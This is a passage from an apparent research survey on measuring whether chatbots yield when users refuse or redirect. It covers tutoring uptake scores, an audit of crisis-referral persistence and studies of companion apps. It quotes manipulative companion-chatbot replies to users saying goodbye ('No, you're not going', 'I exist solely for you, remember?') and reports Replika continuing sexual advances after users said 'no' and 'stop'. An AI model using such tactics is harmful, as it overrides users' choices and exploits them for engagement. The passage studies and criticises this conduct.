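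The window also lacks a baseline for chance. If a fifth of all utterances qualified as responses and they occurred at random, at least one would appear among the next three with probability

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

An uptake rate of about half could then mean that nobody was responding to anybody. The dependence score avoids this problem by comparing each reply with randomly chosen replies. Zhu and colleagues state that their rates show only which utterances occur near each other. Researchers could improve these rates by subtracting the rate measured after randomly chosen utterances.

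### Uptake scores for AI tutors

Several studies have applied measures of uptake to language models' replies, mostly in tutoring. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPT-4-based tutor with human tutors on 210 maths problems. Another language model played the student. Five people with teaching experience read the start of each pair of conversations and chose the more engaging tutor, meaning the one that better kept the student involved.

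The AI tutor had higher uptake scores on average, but the difference in uptake had a correlation of only 0.06 with the annotators' choices. With 210 pairs, the 95% interval is about −0.08 to 0.19, so there may be no relationship.

One reason may be that the uptake calculation left out each tutor's first message, because no message came before it. In that message, the AI tutor either built on the student's written solution or ignored it and started again. The annotators clearly preferred the AI tutor when it built on the student's work, and preferred the human tutor when the AI started again. The score may therefore have missed the part of the conversation where uptake mattered most to the annotators.

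Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, measured a narrower kind of uptake, in which the tutor restates the student's answer in other words. They compared replies by seven language models and by human tutors to the same student mistakes. Replies with more restating got higher overall quality ratings, but restating had no clear relationship with whether the reply told the student what to do next. More polite replies did worse at this. These results support scoring the acknowledgement separately from the main action, since a reply can be polite and show an understanding of what the student said without moving the task forward. The paper is inconsistent about whether models restate more or less than expert tutors.

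In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured uptake in the other direction, by how far students followed the tutor's lead. GPT-5-mini rated each turn in about 9,000 tutoring chats, and the researchers converted the averages to a scale from −1 (the student sets the agenda) to +1 (the student follows the tutor). Averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 in four collections designed to show good tutoring, and from −0.07 to 0.68 in five collections from real chatbot use. In real use, students often ignored the chatbot's guiding question and asked for what they wanted. Neagu and colleagues don't think this is necessarily bad for learning.

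Two people who reviewed 282 of the chats agreed with 79% of GPT-5-mini's scores. They saw each score before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree. They also had trouble distinguishing students who only followed the tutor from those who also added something of their own.

The same scale could rate whether a chatbot follows the user's lead. In turn 4, the chatbot accepts the user's topic and then sets its own agenda, so a single rating would fall somewhere in the middle. The judge would need to rate those two actions separately.

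Neagu and colleagues' existing scores could also help locate redirections, since a low score often means the student has tried to change direction. Researchers could then check whether the chatbot's next reply returned to its earlier question. The scoring instructions would need a small change first, because their definition of low uptake assumes that the chatbot ends up following the student. A judge applying it literally could overlook attempts that the chatbot ignored.

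## An audit of chatbots after users refuse a referral and change the subject

A simpler way to detect a model returning to what it said earlier is to count how often it repeats one recognisable suggestion after the user says no. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, did this with referrals, or recommendations to seek help outside the conversation. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts, refuses outside help and then asks to change the subject. Many people would defend a chatbot that persists here, so the audit also tests whether a measure can count persistence without treating it as a fault.

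### The three phases

The audit covered 17 chatbots from eight companies, each with its default settings and no operator's instructions. Every chatbot had 150 conversations, and each one followed the same script:

1. **Disclosure.** The user sends one of 15 opening messages, which clinical psychologists adapted from a standard scale of suicide risk. Five express a passive wish to be dead, five express active thoughts of suicide, and five express some intent to act.
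2. **Refusal.** Once a reply contains a referral, the user declines it. The user declines again only if the next reply still contains a referral, up to 10 times.
3. **Topic change.** The user asks, "Can we talk about something else?" and then sends 10 lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replies.

Even a passing mention of a crisis line, a doctor, a friend or being with another person counted as a referral. The chatbots behaved almost identically at the disclosure stage. They gave a referral in the first reply in 2,542 of the 2,550 conversations, and soon after in the other eight.

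The main score, which Nepal and colleagues call persistence, is the number of refusals, from 0 to 10, after which the chatbot was still referring the user elsewhere. It covers only referrals, so a chatbot that dropped them but kept asking whether the user was safe would score zero.

The same count applies to the sample dialogue if we treat turn 3, where the user ignores the offer to plan day one, as a refusal. The model repeats the offer in turn 4, the user refuses again in turn 5, and the model drops it in turn 6, so its persistence is 1.

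### From one refusal to ten

Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest mean persistence, at 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest, at 9.94. Eight chatbots dropped the referral after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 698 conversations (27.4%), the chatbot still gave a referral after the tenth refusal. Companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

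After the user changed the subject, the chatbot made at least one more referral in 53.6% of conversations. The share was 1.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 99.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table gives the percentages for eight of the chatbots, from highest to lowest.

| Chatbot | Conversations with a referral after all 10 refusals | Conversations with a referral after the topic change | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Replies after the topic change that asked about safety |
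|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 99.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3 | 82.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 89.3 | 97.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7 | 54.7 | 99.2 | 53.9 |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0 | 34.0 | 98.4 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 1.3 | 83.5 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 58.7 | 90.7 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 22.7 |

### Why the count is a strong measure

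Every chatbot received the same refusals in the same order, so differences between users can't explain the gap between 0.01 and 9.94. Each refusal also gives the chatbot exactly one chance to repeat the referral, so the denominator is the number of refusals.

A referral is also fairly easy to recognise. Deciding whether a reply points to outside help is apparently easier to do consistently than making broader judgements about crisis support. For *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 crisis conversations written by clinicians and counsellors, clinicians' labels for individual turns were too unreliable to use.

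Nepal and colleagues sensibly averaged over conversations rather than over refusals. The refusal phase ends as soon as the chatbot drops the referral, so persistent chatbots receive many more refusals than the others. Based on the published means, the script sent about 10,850 refusals, and a referral followed roughly 83% of them. That figure would suggest that chatbots nearly always persist, although about half of them usually stopped straight away.

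The limit of 10 refusals hides some differences among the most persistent chatbots. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 8.17 and reached the limit in 66% of its conversations. If it was equally likely to drop the referral after every refusal, that chance was

1 − 0.66^(1/10) ≈ 0.04

and with no limit it would have lasted about 24 refusals on average. Few real users would refuse that often, so the limit does little practical harm, but a score near 10 should be read as "10 or more".

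### How reliable the coding is

Two language models coded the replies. During the conversations, Mistral Small classified each reply by whether it contained a referral, which determined whether the script sent another refusal. Afterwards, Grok 4.3 coded every reply for referrals and other content. The two models' referral codes matched for 98.6% of 41,038 replies (kappa = 0.97).

A member of the research team also coded 100 replies without seeing Grok's codes. The two sets of codes matched on 90.9% of judgements across 10 labels, with kappas from 0.68 to 0.88. For the presence of a referral, agreement was 94% and kappa was 0.86. The check used only one human rater, and all 100 replies came from the 11 chatbots tested first.

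Labeling mistakes matter most in the reply that ends the refusal phase, because a missed referral there stops the count. Grok labeled 209 of 1,831 such replies (11.4%) as containing a missed referral. Its labels for the type of referral were less reliable, but most of these referrals seemed to be advice to be near other people or brief mentions of a crisis line. When Nepal and colleagues added one refusal to the count for each of these conversations, no chatbot's mean rose by more than 0.21. This correction could understate the error for a persistent chatbot, which might have continued for several more refusals, but the error can't account for the difference between the highest and lowest means.

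Counting empty replies as dropping the referral caused a smaller error. Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped early in only one conversation, which ended with an empty reply. Without that conversation, the model's mean is exactly 10.

The audit also found that chatbots that dropped the referral sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80), but the coding for this finding is weaker. The label for this behaviour had the lowest agreement with the human rater, and when three other models recoded a sample of replies, their rankings of the chatbots correlated with Grok's at only 0.51 to 0.89. The script also encourages the behaviour, because in the first refusal the user says they would rather keep talking to the chatbot.

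### Problems with comparing chatbots after the topic change

By the time the user asks to change the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash has usually received 10 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 only one, so their rates of renewed referral describe different situations. A chatbot that has just written 11 referrals may write another because it is continuing a pattern, whereas one that dropped the referral long ago has to bring it back, which is closer to what "renewed" means. Researchers could separate these two cases by changing the subject after a randomly chosen number of refusals, regardless of what the chatbot has said.

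The rate of renewal also depends on the length of the phase. There are 11 replies after the user asks to change the subject, and one referral in any of them is enough. If each reply independently had a 7% chance of containing a referral, the share of conversations with at least one would be

1 − 0.93¹¹ ≈ 0.55

which is close to the overall figure of 53.6%. A chatbot that mentions a crisis line once as it accepts the new topic gets the same mark as one that does so in all 11 replies. For a measure of yielding, the reply to "Can we talk about something else?" deserves its own figure, followed by the number of later replies with a referral.

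The user's lines about history are scripted and don't respond to what the chatbot writes. After the topic change, GPT-5.6 Luna asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies, and each time the user kept talking about castles or clocks. A person might have answered the question, objected to it or left. A chatbot might also reasonably take the lack of an answer as a reason to ask again, so the script could be causing some of the persistence that the audit measures.

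Even with these problems, the results show that persistence isn't a single trait. How long a chatbot kept referring the user elsewhere was almost uncorrelated with how often it asked about safety after the topic change (−0.04). Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral but hardly ever asked about safety, while GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the referral and also asked about safety.

Persisting with a referral after the user refuses it is different from returning to it after the user changes the subject. Based on the published figures, the rank correlation between the two behaviors is about 0.63 across all 17 chatbots, but about −0.75 among the nine least persistent. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral almost every time the user first refused, then raised it again in 76% of conversations after the user had changed the subject. A test that stopped at the first reply without a referral would have classed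 the model as yielding.

### Severity and newer versions

The chatbots sustained 3.01 refusals on average after users expressed a passive wish to be dead, 3.30 after active thoughts of suicide and 4.27 after a statement of intent. Severity made some difference, but much less than the choice of chatbot did.

Severity mattered more after the topic change, when the share of conversations with a renewed referral rose from 40.0% for passive thoughts to 68.4% for intent. Adjusted for differences between chatbots, the odds ratio was 10.07. The odds are the share of conversations with a referral divided by the share without one, so a chatbot that renewed the referral in 24% of conversations after passive thoughts would do so in about 76% after a statement of intent. The overall rise is smaller because some chatbots almost always renewed the referral and others almost never did, regardless of severity.

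The audit tested five chatbots alongside their predecessors, and all five newer versions were less persistent. The two large declines were both at OpenAI, including a drop from 8.17 refusals for GPT-5.6 Luna to about 4 for GPT-6 Luna. Both Claude lines were already close to zero. Gemini Flash fell from 9.94 to 9.33, but more than half of that difference disappears when conversations that ended in an empty reply are excluded.

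The decline doesn't clearly extend to renewed referrals after users changed the subject. These became much less common between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna (89.3% to 54.7%), but more common between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 (58.7% to 76.0%). In the other three model lines, the rate changed by four percentage points or less. Nepal and colleagues say their data can't explain why newer versions persist less when users refuse.

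### How much persistence is right?

One argument for continued concern is that people often turn down help they may need. About 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) report in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Nepal and colleagues write that people with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. A first refusal is therefore weak evidence that a person is safe.

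Some reasons for refusing may also be open to discussion. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes a study of 376 callers to an American crisis line, in which 44% of the at-risk callers who received a referral later used mental health care. The main barriers were attitudes, money and how services are organised. A chatbot that learned a user had refused because of cost could suggest free help.

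This is a stronger reason to ask why the user refuses than to repeat the referral. Programmes that train the public to respond to suicide risk also encourage people to understand the obstacles to seeking help and work through them. Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

One reason to respect a refusal is that adults can ordinarily decide whom to talk to. Another is that repeating the referral may drive the user away. By the fifth repetition, the user knows the crisis line exists, and another mention may show only that the chatbot isn't listening. If the user then leaves, the chatbot can no longer help.

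Referrals can also feel like a way of ending the conversation. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) used a survey of 53 people and 16 interviews to study what happens when chatbots decline to discuss sensitive matters with people seeking mental health support. Participants, who included users and professionals, described the referral as part of a longer experience, shaped by what the user expected beforehand and what happened afterwards. The study didn't test whether repeating a referral does harm, but it is a reason to judge referrals by their effect on the person as well as by whether the chatbot gives them.

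Both sides can object to a chatbot that withdraws. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of risk increased. They warn that users may feel dismissed or abandoned. A chatbot can avoid this by staying in the conversation, with or without another referral. But if it offers itself as a replacement for other people, it raises a separate concern about keeping users engaged.

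The disagreement depends largely on whether one more referral makes a person more likely to contact help and whether it makes them more likely to leave. Both effects are unknown, and the audit can't estimate them because it involved no people. Nepal and colleagues think that dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify and that repetition alone isn't enough, but they leave open how much persistence is right.

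### Reporting a rate without a verdict

A measure can leave that question open too. Let *R*(*k*) be the share of conversations in which the chatbot is still making referrals after *k* refusals. Then

mean persistence = *R*(1) + *R*(2) + … + *R*(10)

The separate shares are more useful than their sum. Suppose one chatbot drops the referral at once in half of its conversations and never drops it in the other half, while another always stops after five refusals. Both have a mean of 5, but only the second follows a consistent policy.

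With the full set of shares, readers can apply their own standard. Neither chatbot would ever satisfy a clinician who wanted one to three further attempts. The first makes too few in half of its conversations and too many in the other half, and the second always makes too many. Someone who preferred four to six attempts would approve of the second chatbot in every conversation.

A report could give these shares separately for each level of severity, because many people would accept more attempts after a statement of intent. It should also record what each repetition adds. At present, "The crisis line is free, if cost is the problem" counts as a referral, and so does giving the same telephone number for the sixth time. Comparing the wording wouldn't distinguish them, since all 1,491 non-empty replies Gemini 3.7 Flash gave to refusals were different. Coders would need separate labels for a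 new option, a question about obstacles and a plain repetition.

Clinicians and people who have experienced suicidal thoughts could then judge separately which combinations are acceptable. For the sample dialogue, the same report would state that the model repeated its offer once and added nothing new.

### Scripted and simulated users

A fixed script makes conversations comparable, but the scripted messages can't respond to what the chatbot says. The usual alternative is a simulated user, a language model that plays the person and reacts to each reply. *SimulatorArena* (2025) argues for simulators as a cheap substitute for people, partly because messages written in advance lead to shallow, unnatural conversations. Nepal and colleagues accept that the chatbots might behave differently with simulated users who have an age, a history and circumstances.

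Simulated users tend to be too agreeable, which makes it difficult to test refusals with them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same customer-service tasks with the same assistant. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators, which gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations.

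*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared simulated users with the real users in about 1,000 chatbot conversations, 62 of them about mental health, and found that the simulated users gave much more positive feedback and caused less friction. The real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while the simulators that worked from a prompt alone wrote between 309 and 2,102. The study can't show whether simulators change the subject realistically, because Liu and colleagues selected conversations about a single task and sometimes cut off the part where a user moved on to something else.

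Simulated therapy clients have had similar faults. According to *PatientAct* (2026), the shortcomings of earlier systems include cooperating too much and showing no resistance or only one-dimensional resistance. Its own simulator improved most on resistance. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a suicide-risk evaluation with 10 simulated users, acknowledges that models may fail to capture the shame and stigma of someone seeking help. If a simulated user gave in after one polite refusal, every chatbot would appear to have hardly persisted.

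Telling a simulator to be more difficult doesn't reliably make it behave like a real person. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, had models continue transcripts of meetings and debates by writing every speaker's part. On a ten-point scale of collaborativeness, the human conversations scored 5.7 and GPT-4.1's scored 8.6 when it wrote one turn at a time. When the researchers told it to match the human frequency of misunderstandings, interruptions and similar behaviour, its score fell to 1.3. In search conversations, *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and that a classifier could still tell the two apart after several changes to the prompt.

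Training a model on real users' messages is more promising. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this with about 344,000 ChatGPT conversations, and also taught the model when to end a conversation. They tested whether a simulated user keeps to its purpose when the assistant suggests something else, as a user who refuses an offer must. Their model did this better than ordinary assistants playing users. When it played the user in coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. But in the customer-service comparison, the same simulator scored only 62.0 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people. The best simulator scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

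Scripted user turns also distort results. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models track changing requirements in everyday tasks. Models passed 43.5% of cases when the user's information came from fixed templates and 36.5% when a simulated user reacted to their replies. Reusing user turns from another model's conversation had a larger effect. When one model had passed a scenario and another had failed it, giving the failing model the user turns from the passing model's conversation turned 45.8% of failures into passes, and the reverse swap turned 54.2% of passes into failures. Only 3.6% of verdicts changed when a model received user turns from one of its own earlier conversations.

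The referral audit avoids this problem because its user messages don't come from a conversation with any of the chatbots. A responsive user could still change its absolute rates, and perhaps some of its rankings, since chatbots that ask many questions lose more when nobody answers them. A different user would be much less likely to remove the difference between chatbots that stop at once and those that never stop.

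One compromise would be to follow Chen and colleagues' simulator, in which fixed rules decide what the user does next and a language model only puts it into words. In a test of referrals, the rules would determine when the user refuses and when they change the subject, so the count would still have a clear denominator. The model would make each line fit the conversation, for example by briefly answering a question about safety before refusing again. Researchers could also run the fixed script and compare the results. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking simulations against a smaller number of conversations with people. Here, clinicians or trained actors could play the user, so that nobody in a crisis would have to take part.

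## Companion chatbots that hold on to users who say goodbye

A user who refuses a referral may still want to talk, but a user who says goodbye wants the conversation to end. Ending a conversation takes some cooperation. In *Opening up Closings* (1973), Schegloff and Sacks observed that a conversation "does not simply end, but is brought to a close", and they traced the difficulty to turn-taking. Every finished turn makes room for another, so if one person just stops talking, the other expects somebody to fill the silence. People usually solve this by exchanging goodbyes, after which neither has to speak. Often one person first says "well" or "okay", which gives the other a last chance to bring something up.

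A goodbye is a redirection that the other party has to help complete, and unlike "never mind" or "got it", it closes the whole conversation. A chatbot normally answers every message, so the conversation continues for as long as the user politely answers each reply, although the user can close the app without waiting for one. A chatbot yields to a goodbye if it says goodbye back and doesn't start anything new.

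Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or fictional characters. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising and benefit when people stay longer, which gives them a reason not to yield when a user wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user says goodbye and how people react.

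### How often users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first searched 25,658 conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot (an older chatbot), 11.5% of those with Flourish (a wellness companion) and 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness. The combined rate is 12.8%, so most conversations ended without a recognisable farewell and can't be used to measure how chatbots handle goodbyes. The paper later gives the figure as nearly a quarter of users, but only Cleverbot's rate is that high.

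Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. De Freitas and colleagues take this as a sign that involved users are more inclined to say goodbye. But some of the increase could arise because the search covered every message, which gave longer conversations more chances to match, or because a chatbot that resists a goodbye makes the conversation longer.

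### The audit of 1,200 farewells

The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot. The researchers then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app.

Two of the authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

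| Tactic | Example or description | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 79 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 58 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 50 |
| Ignoring the farewell | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not sent it | 12 |

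The counts add up to 401, but only 374 replies were manipulative, because some used more than one tactic. Ignoring the farewell, the plainest form of persistence, was the rarest. The chatbots nearly always acknowledged that the user was leaving, but many then objected to it.

The headline rate of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 farewells) excludes Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies. Across all 1,200 farewells, the rate is 31.2%. The paper's closing discussion gives it as "nearly half", which matches neither figure. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas called the number "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated". The same article describes it as a share of conversations in which users announced they were leaving, but no human users took part in the audit.

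The rate also varied widely between apps: 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The 37.4% average weights each app equally, regardless of how many people use it, so it doesn't estimate how often real users meet resistance when they say goodbye. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so a high rate could come from the characters as well as from the underlying model.

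Agreement between the coders was very high, with an alpha between 0.91 and 1 for every app. De Freitas and colleagues say they analysed only replies on which both coders agreed, yet the percentages use all 200 replies per app. This inconsistency hardly matters, because if the figure is Krippendorff's alpha, 0.91 for Chai corresponds to about four disputed replies out of 200. A more serious limitation is that the coders developed the categories themselves from the same replies. Coders from outside the team might count different replies as "manipulation".

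### Manipulation and failure to yield

The audit measured emotional manipulation, which only partly overlaps with failure to yield. Suppose the user in the sample dialogue had answered turn 6 with "I'll write it tomorrow. Bye!" A reply of "Leaving already? Sleep well!" could count as premature exit, although it lets the user go. "Bye! By the way, is it a big wedding?" keeps the conversation open, but a friendly question might not fit any of the six tactics. Coders could avoid this mismatch by recording separately whether the reply returns the goodbye, opens something new, and makes an emotional appeal.

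The audit also lacks a human baseline. Friends say "before you go" too, and the words people use to lead up to a goodbye invite it. The audit's code for fear of missing out covers both the courteous use, when the speaker has remembered something important, and the trick, when there is nothing to tell. To separate them, the researchers would have had to ask "What is it?" and read the answer.

Each test stopped after one reply, so it can't show how many times a user would have to say goodbye before the chatbot stopped trying to keep them. The referral audit's design, which allowed up to ten refusals, would work here too, with the number of goodbyes needed as the score.

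### What people did after a manipulative reply

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with US adults. The abstract lists 3,300 participants, but the analysed samples add up to 3,458. Of these, 2,321 chatted with a companion and 1,137 only read a short exchange.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. They then had to send one of three farewells. Jessie answered with a friendly goodbye or with one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The experiment left out the tactic of ignoring the farewell.

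The table shows averages from this experiment, plus the intention to stop using the app from the experiment in which people only read the exchange.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
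| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The most effective added about 3.4 messages (an average of 3.60, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply) and 82 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times, which seems to mean 14 times more, since 3.60 is nearly 16 times 0.23. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone writes back after a friendly goodbye.

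These messages were also short. People who heard that Jessie had "one more thing" to say wrote about five words per message, compared with about ten after the restraint reply. They typically asked what it was.

The comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from emotion, because the neutral reply differs from the other five in two ways. It makes no emotional appeal, and it completes the exchange of goodbyes, while the others leave something for the user to answer. A dull question such as "Did you mention a dentist's appointment?" might have kept people almost as long. Adding a reply that calls for an answer but makes no emotional appeal would separate the two effects.

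It is also unclear how much participants wanted to leave, because they were following instructions to say goodbye at a set moment. Outside the experiment, a user with a train to catch might ignore "one more thing", and a lonely user at midnight might stay much longer than 98 seconds.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the tactic works better after a longer chat. It compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral goodbye after either five or fifteen minutes of chat. The reply again prolonged the conversation, and the length of the earlier chat made no detectable difference. But this range is narrow, so the result is little evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

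### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. In the first experiment, anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. This would fit people sending a quick, annoyed answer and then leaving. Curiosity explained the increases in messages, words and time after the "one more thing" reply. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increases.

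The second experiment gives the clearest evidence against enjoyment as the reason people keep chatting. After the longer chat, people who read the "one more thing" reply rated their curiosity about what the chatbot would tell them at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for those who got a neutral goodbye. The two groups gave almost identical ratings for how enjoyable it would be to continue, at 57 and 58.

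The evidence for why the replies work is weaker than the evidence that they work. The researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which they measured only after the conversation ended. People who had stayed may have inferred from staying that they were curious. Curiosity and enjoyment were also strongly correlated (0.74), which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

What people wrote is more direct evidence. Two of the authors coded conversations in which participants had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. They sampled 250, but the published percentages fit a total of 236, perhaps because they dropped those on which they disagreed. The categories could overlap:

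- 75.4% of participants said again that they were leaving
- 42.8% replied politely
- 30.5% continued out of curiosity
- 14.8% reacted negatively

Curiosity came mostly from one tactic, the "one more thing" reply. All 49 people in the sample who read it showed curiosity, compared with 23 of the other 187. Politeness was more widespread. More than half of those who read the neglect reply answered courteously, and one person, after reading that the chatbot wouldn't let them go, offered to talk again after eight that evening.

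### Why engagement is misleading at a goodbye

Most of the people who kept writing after saying goodbye were still trying to leave, so their extra messages are poor evidence that they wanted to talk. A message like "I really do have to go" still raises the message count, so a chatbot can score higher by ignoring the first goodbye.

Of the six replies, restraint ranked second by messages sent and the neutral goodbye ranked last. But people who read these exchanges gave restraint the highest score for wanting to stop using the app. Excluding fear of missing out, the rank correlation between messages sent and wanting to stop is 0.7, so replies that produced more messages also tended to make readers want to stop more. Five replies are too few to support a general law.

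Fear of missing out is the exception. It produced the most engagement without making readers want to stop using the app, recommend against it or sue the company. Readers still found it more manipulative than a neutral reply, as they did all five tactics, but a survey limited to intentions would have missed this. Emotional pressure, neglect and restraint raised both perceived manipulation and the intention to leave, while premature exit clearly raised only perceived manipulation.

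People who stayed after the "one more thing" reply chose to stay and could have left at any moment. That is a fair defence of a single extra minute, but a weaker one of an app that uses the line every night, particularly since the extra time didn't come with more expected enjoyment. The experiments can't settle how people would react to such repetition.

The contrast between engagement and intentions has limits. The people who gave the ratings hadn't chatted with Jessie, and the neutral reply they saw was a blunter "Okay. That's all for now". They also rated a fictional company's app, so they gave up nothing by saying they would stop using it. Following the same users for several months would show whether those who get manipulative replies actually leave sooner.

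Developers could remove most of the distortion simply by ending the engagement count at the user's first clear farewell. They could report the user's later messages separately, as a measure of the effort it took to leave. If a user sends 30 messages, says goodbye and then needs three more messages to leave, the engagement score would be 30 and the effort score 3. Messages after the user reopens the conversation ("Actually, one more question") would count as engagement again.

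### How control feels to users

Message counts can't show whether people feel in control of a conversation they chose to continue. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) interviewed 22 adults who had chatted with a companion called Day for about a month in 2025. The interviews capture how participants experienced control, which the formal rules for assigning control to each turn do not.

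Day had two modes, which participants didn't know about until the end. In one, it was instructed to explore topics in depth and stay on them even when the user tried to deflect. In the other, it followed the user's cues but also "got bored" and switched topics at random.

Eleven of the 22 participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. One felt "pushed" by its questions and said it kept returning to law school after she had tried to change the subject. Another complained that in its other mode, Day moved on after every five answers. In one of the printed conversations, Day says it is bored with "heavy stuff" and asks what is weird about living in South Dakota.

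A chatbot can therefore make people feel they have lost control either by staying on a topic or by leaving it. A persistence rate would detect only the staying. The switching mode might score very well on it, because it readily followed users' cues. Detecting topic changes that nobody asked for would require the separate mark for taking over, suggested for replies to "never mind".

Four participants, however, said they appreciated Day's initiative. One explained that ChatGPT just agreed with her when she vented, so she kept spiralling, whereas Day would break her train of thought by saying it was more curious about something else. Twelve participants wanted to control such behaviour themselves, for example by telling Day not to dig so deep on days when they were tired. No fixed standard for yielding can capture this variation, because the same user might welcome a follow-up question one day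 but not the next.

Users' explanations of a chatbot's behavior are less reliable than their reports of how they felt. One participant thought Day switched topics because it had learned that they didn't want to go deeper, but it was following its instructions. After the researchers revealed Day's instructions, all 22 participants saw their earlier conversations differently. An interview can establish that someone felt ignored, but researchers need the transcript, and ideally the chatbot's instructions, to find out why.

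The study also can't show which mode felt worse overall. The mode depended on the date, so for most participants any difference between modes could also reflect how long they had known Day. Participants were paid to complete at least eight sessions, which gave them a reason not to leave. The researchers coded the interviews by discussion and didn't calculate how well the coders agreed. Above all, the researchers had instructed Day to persist, so the 11 complaints don't indicate how often ordinary chatbots provoke such feelings.

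### Advances that continue after a refusal

Some users of commercial companions report much clearer failures. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) started with 154,315 reviews of Replika posted on the Google Play Store between 2017 and 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept 35,105 that a program classed as negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment, and human annotators confirmed 800.

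In 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%), users complained that the chatbot's sexual behaviour persisted, often after they had objected. One had said no several times, and another reported that the chatbot carried on after the words "no" and "stop". Another code, which could apply to the same reviews, covered 85 in which safety measures had failed. The advances continued after users had marked replies down, ordered the chatbot to stop, or set the relationship to "friend" or "brother".

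Repeating a referral to a crisis line may be defensible because the user could be in danger. Sexual advances after a refusal seem to have no comparable defence. The company may have had a commercial motive, since 93 reviews described flirtation or sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription, but that would not justify the persistence.

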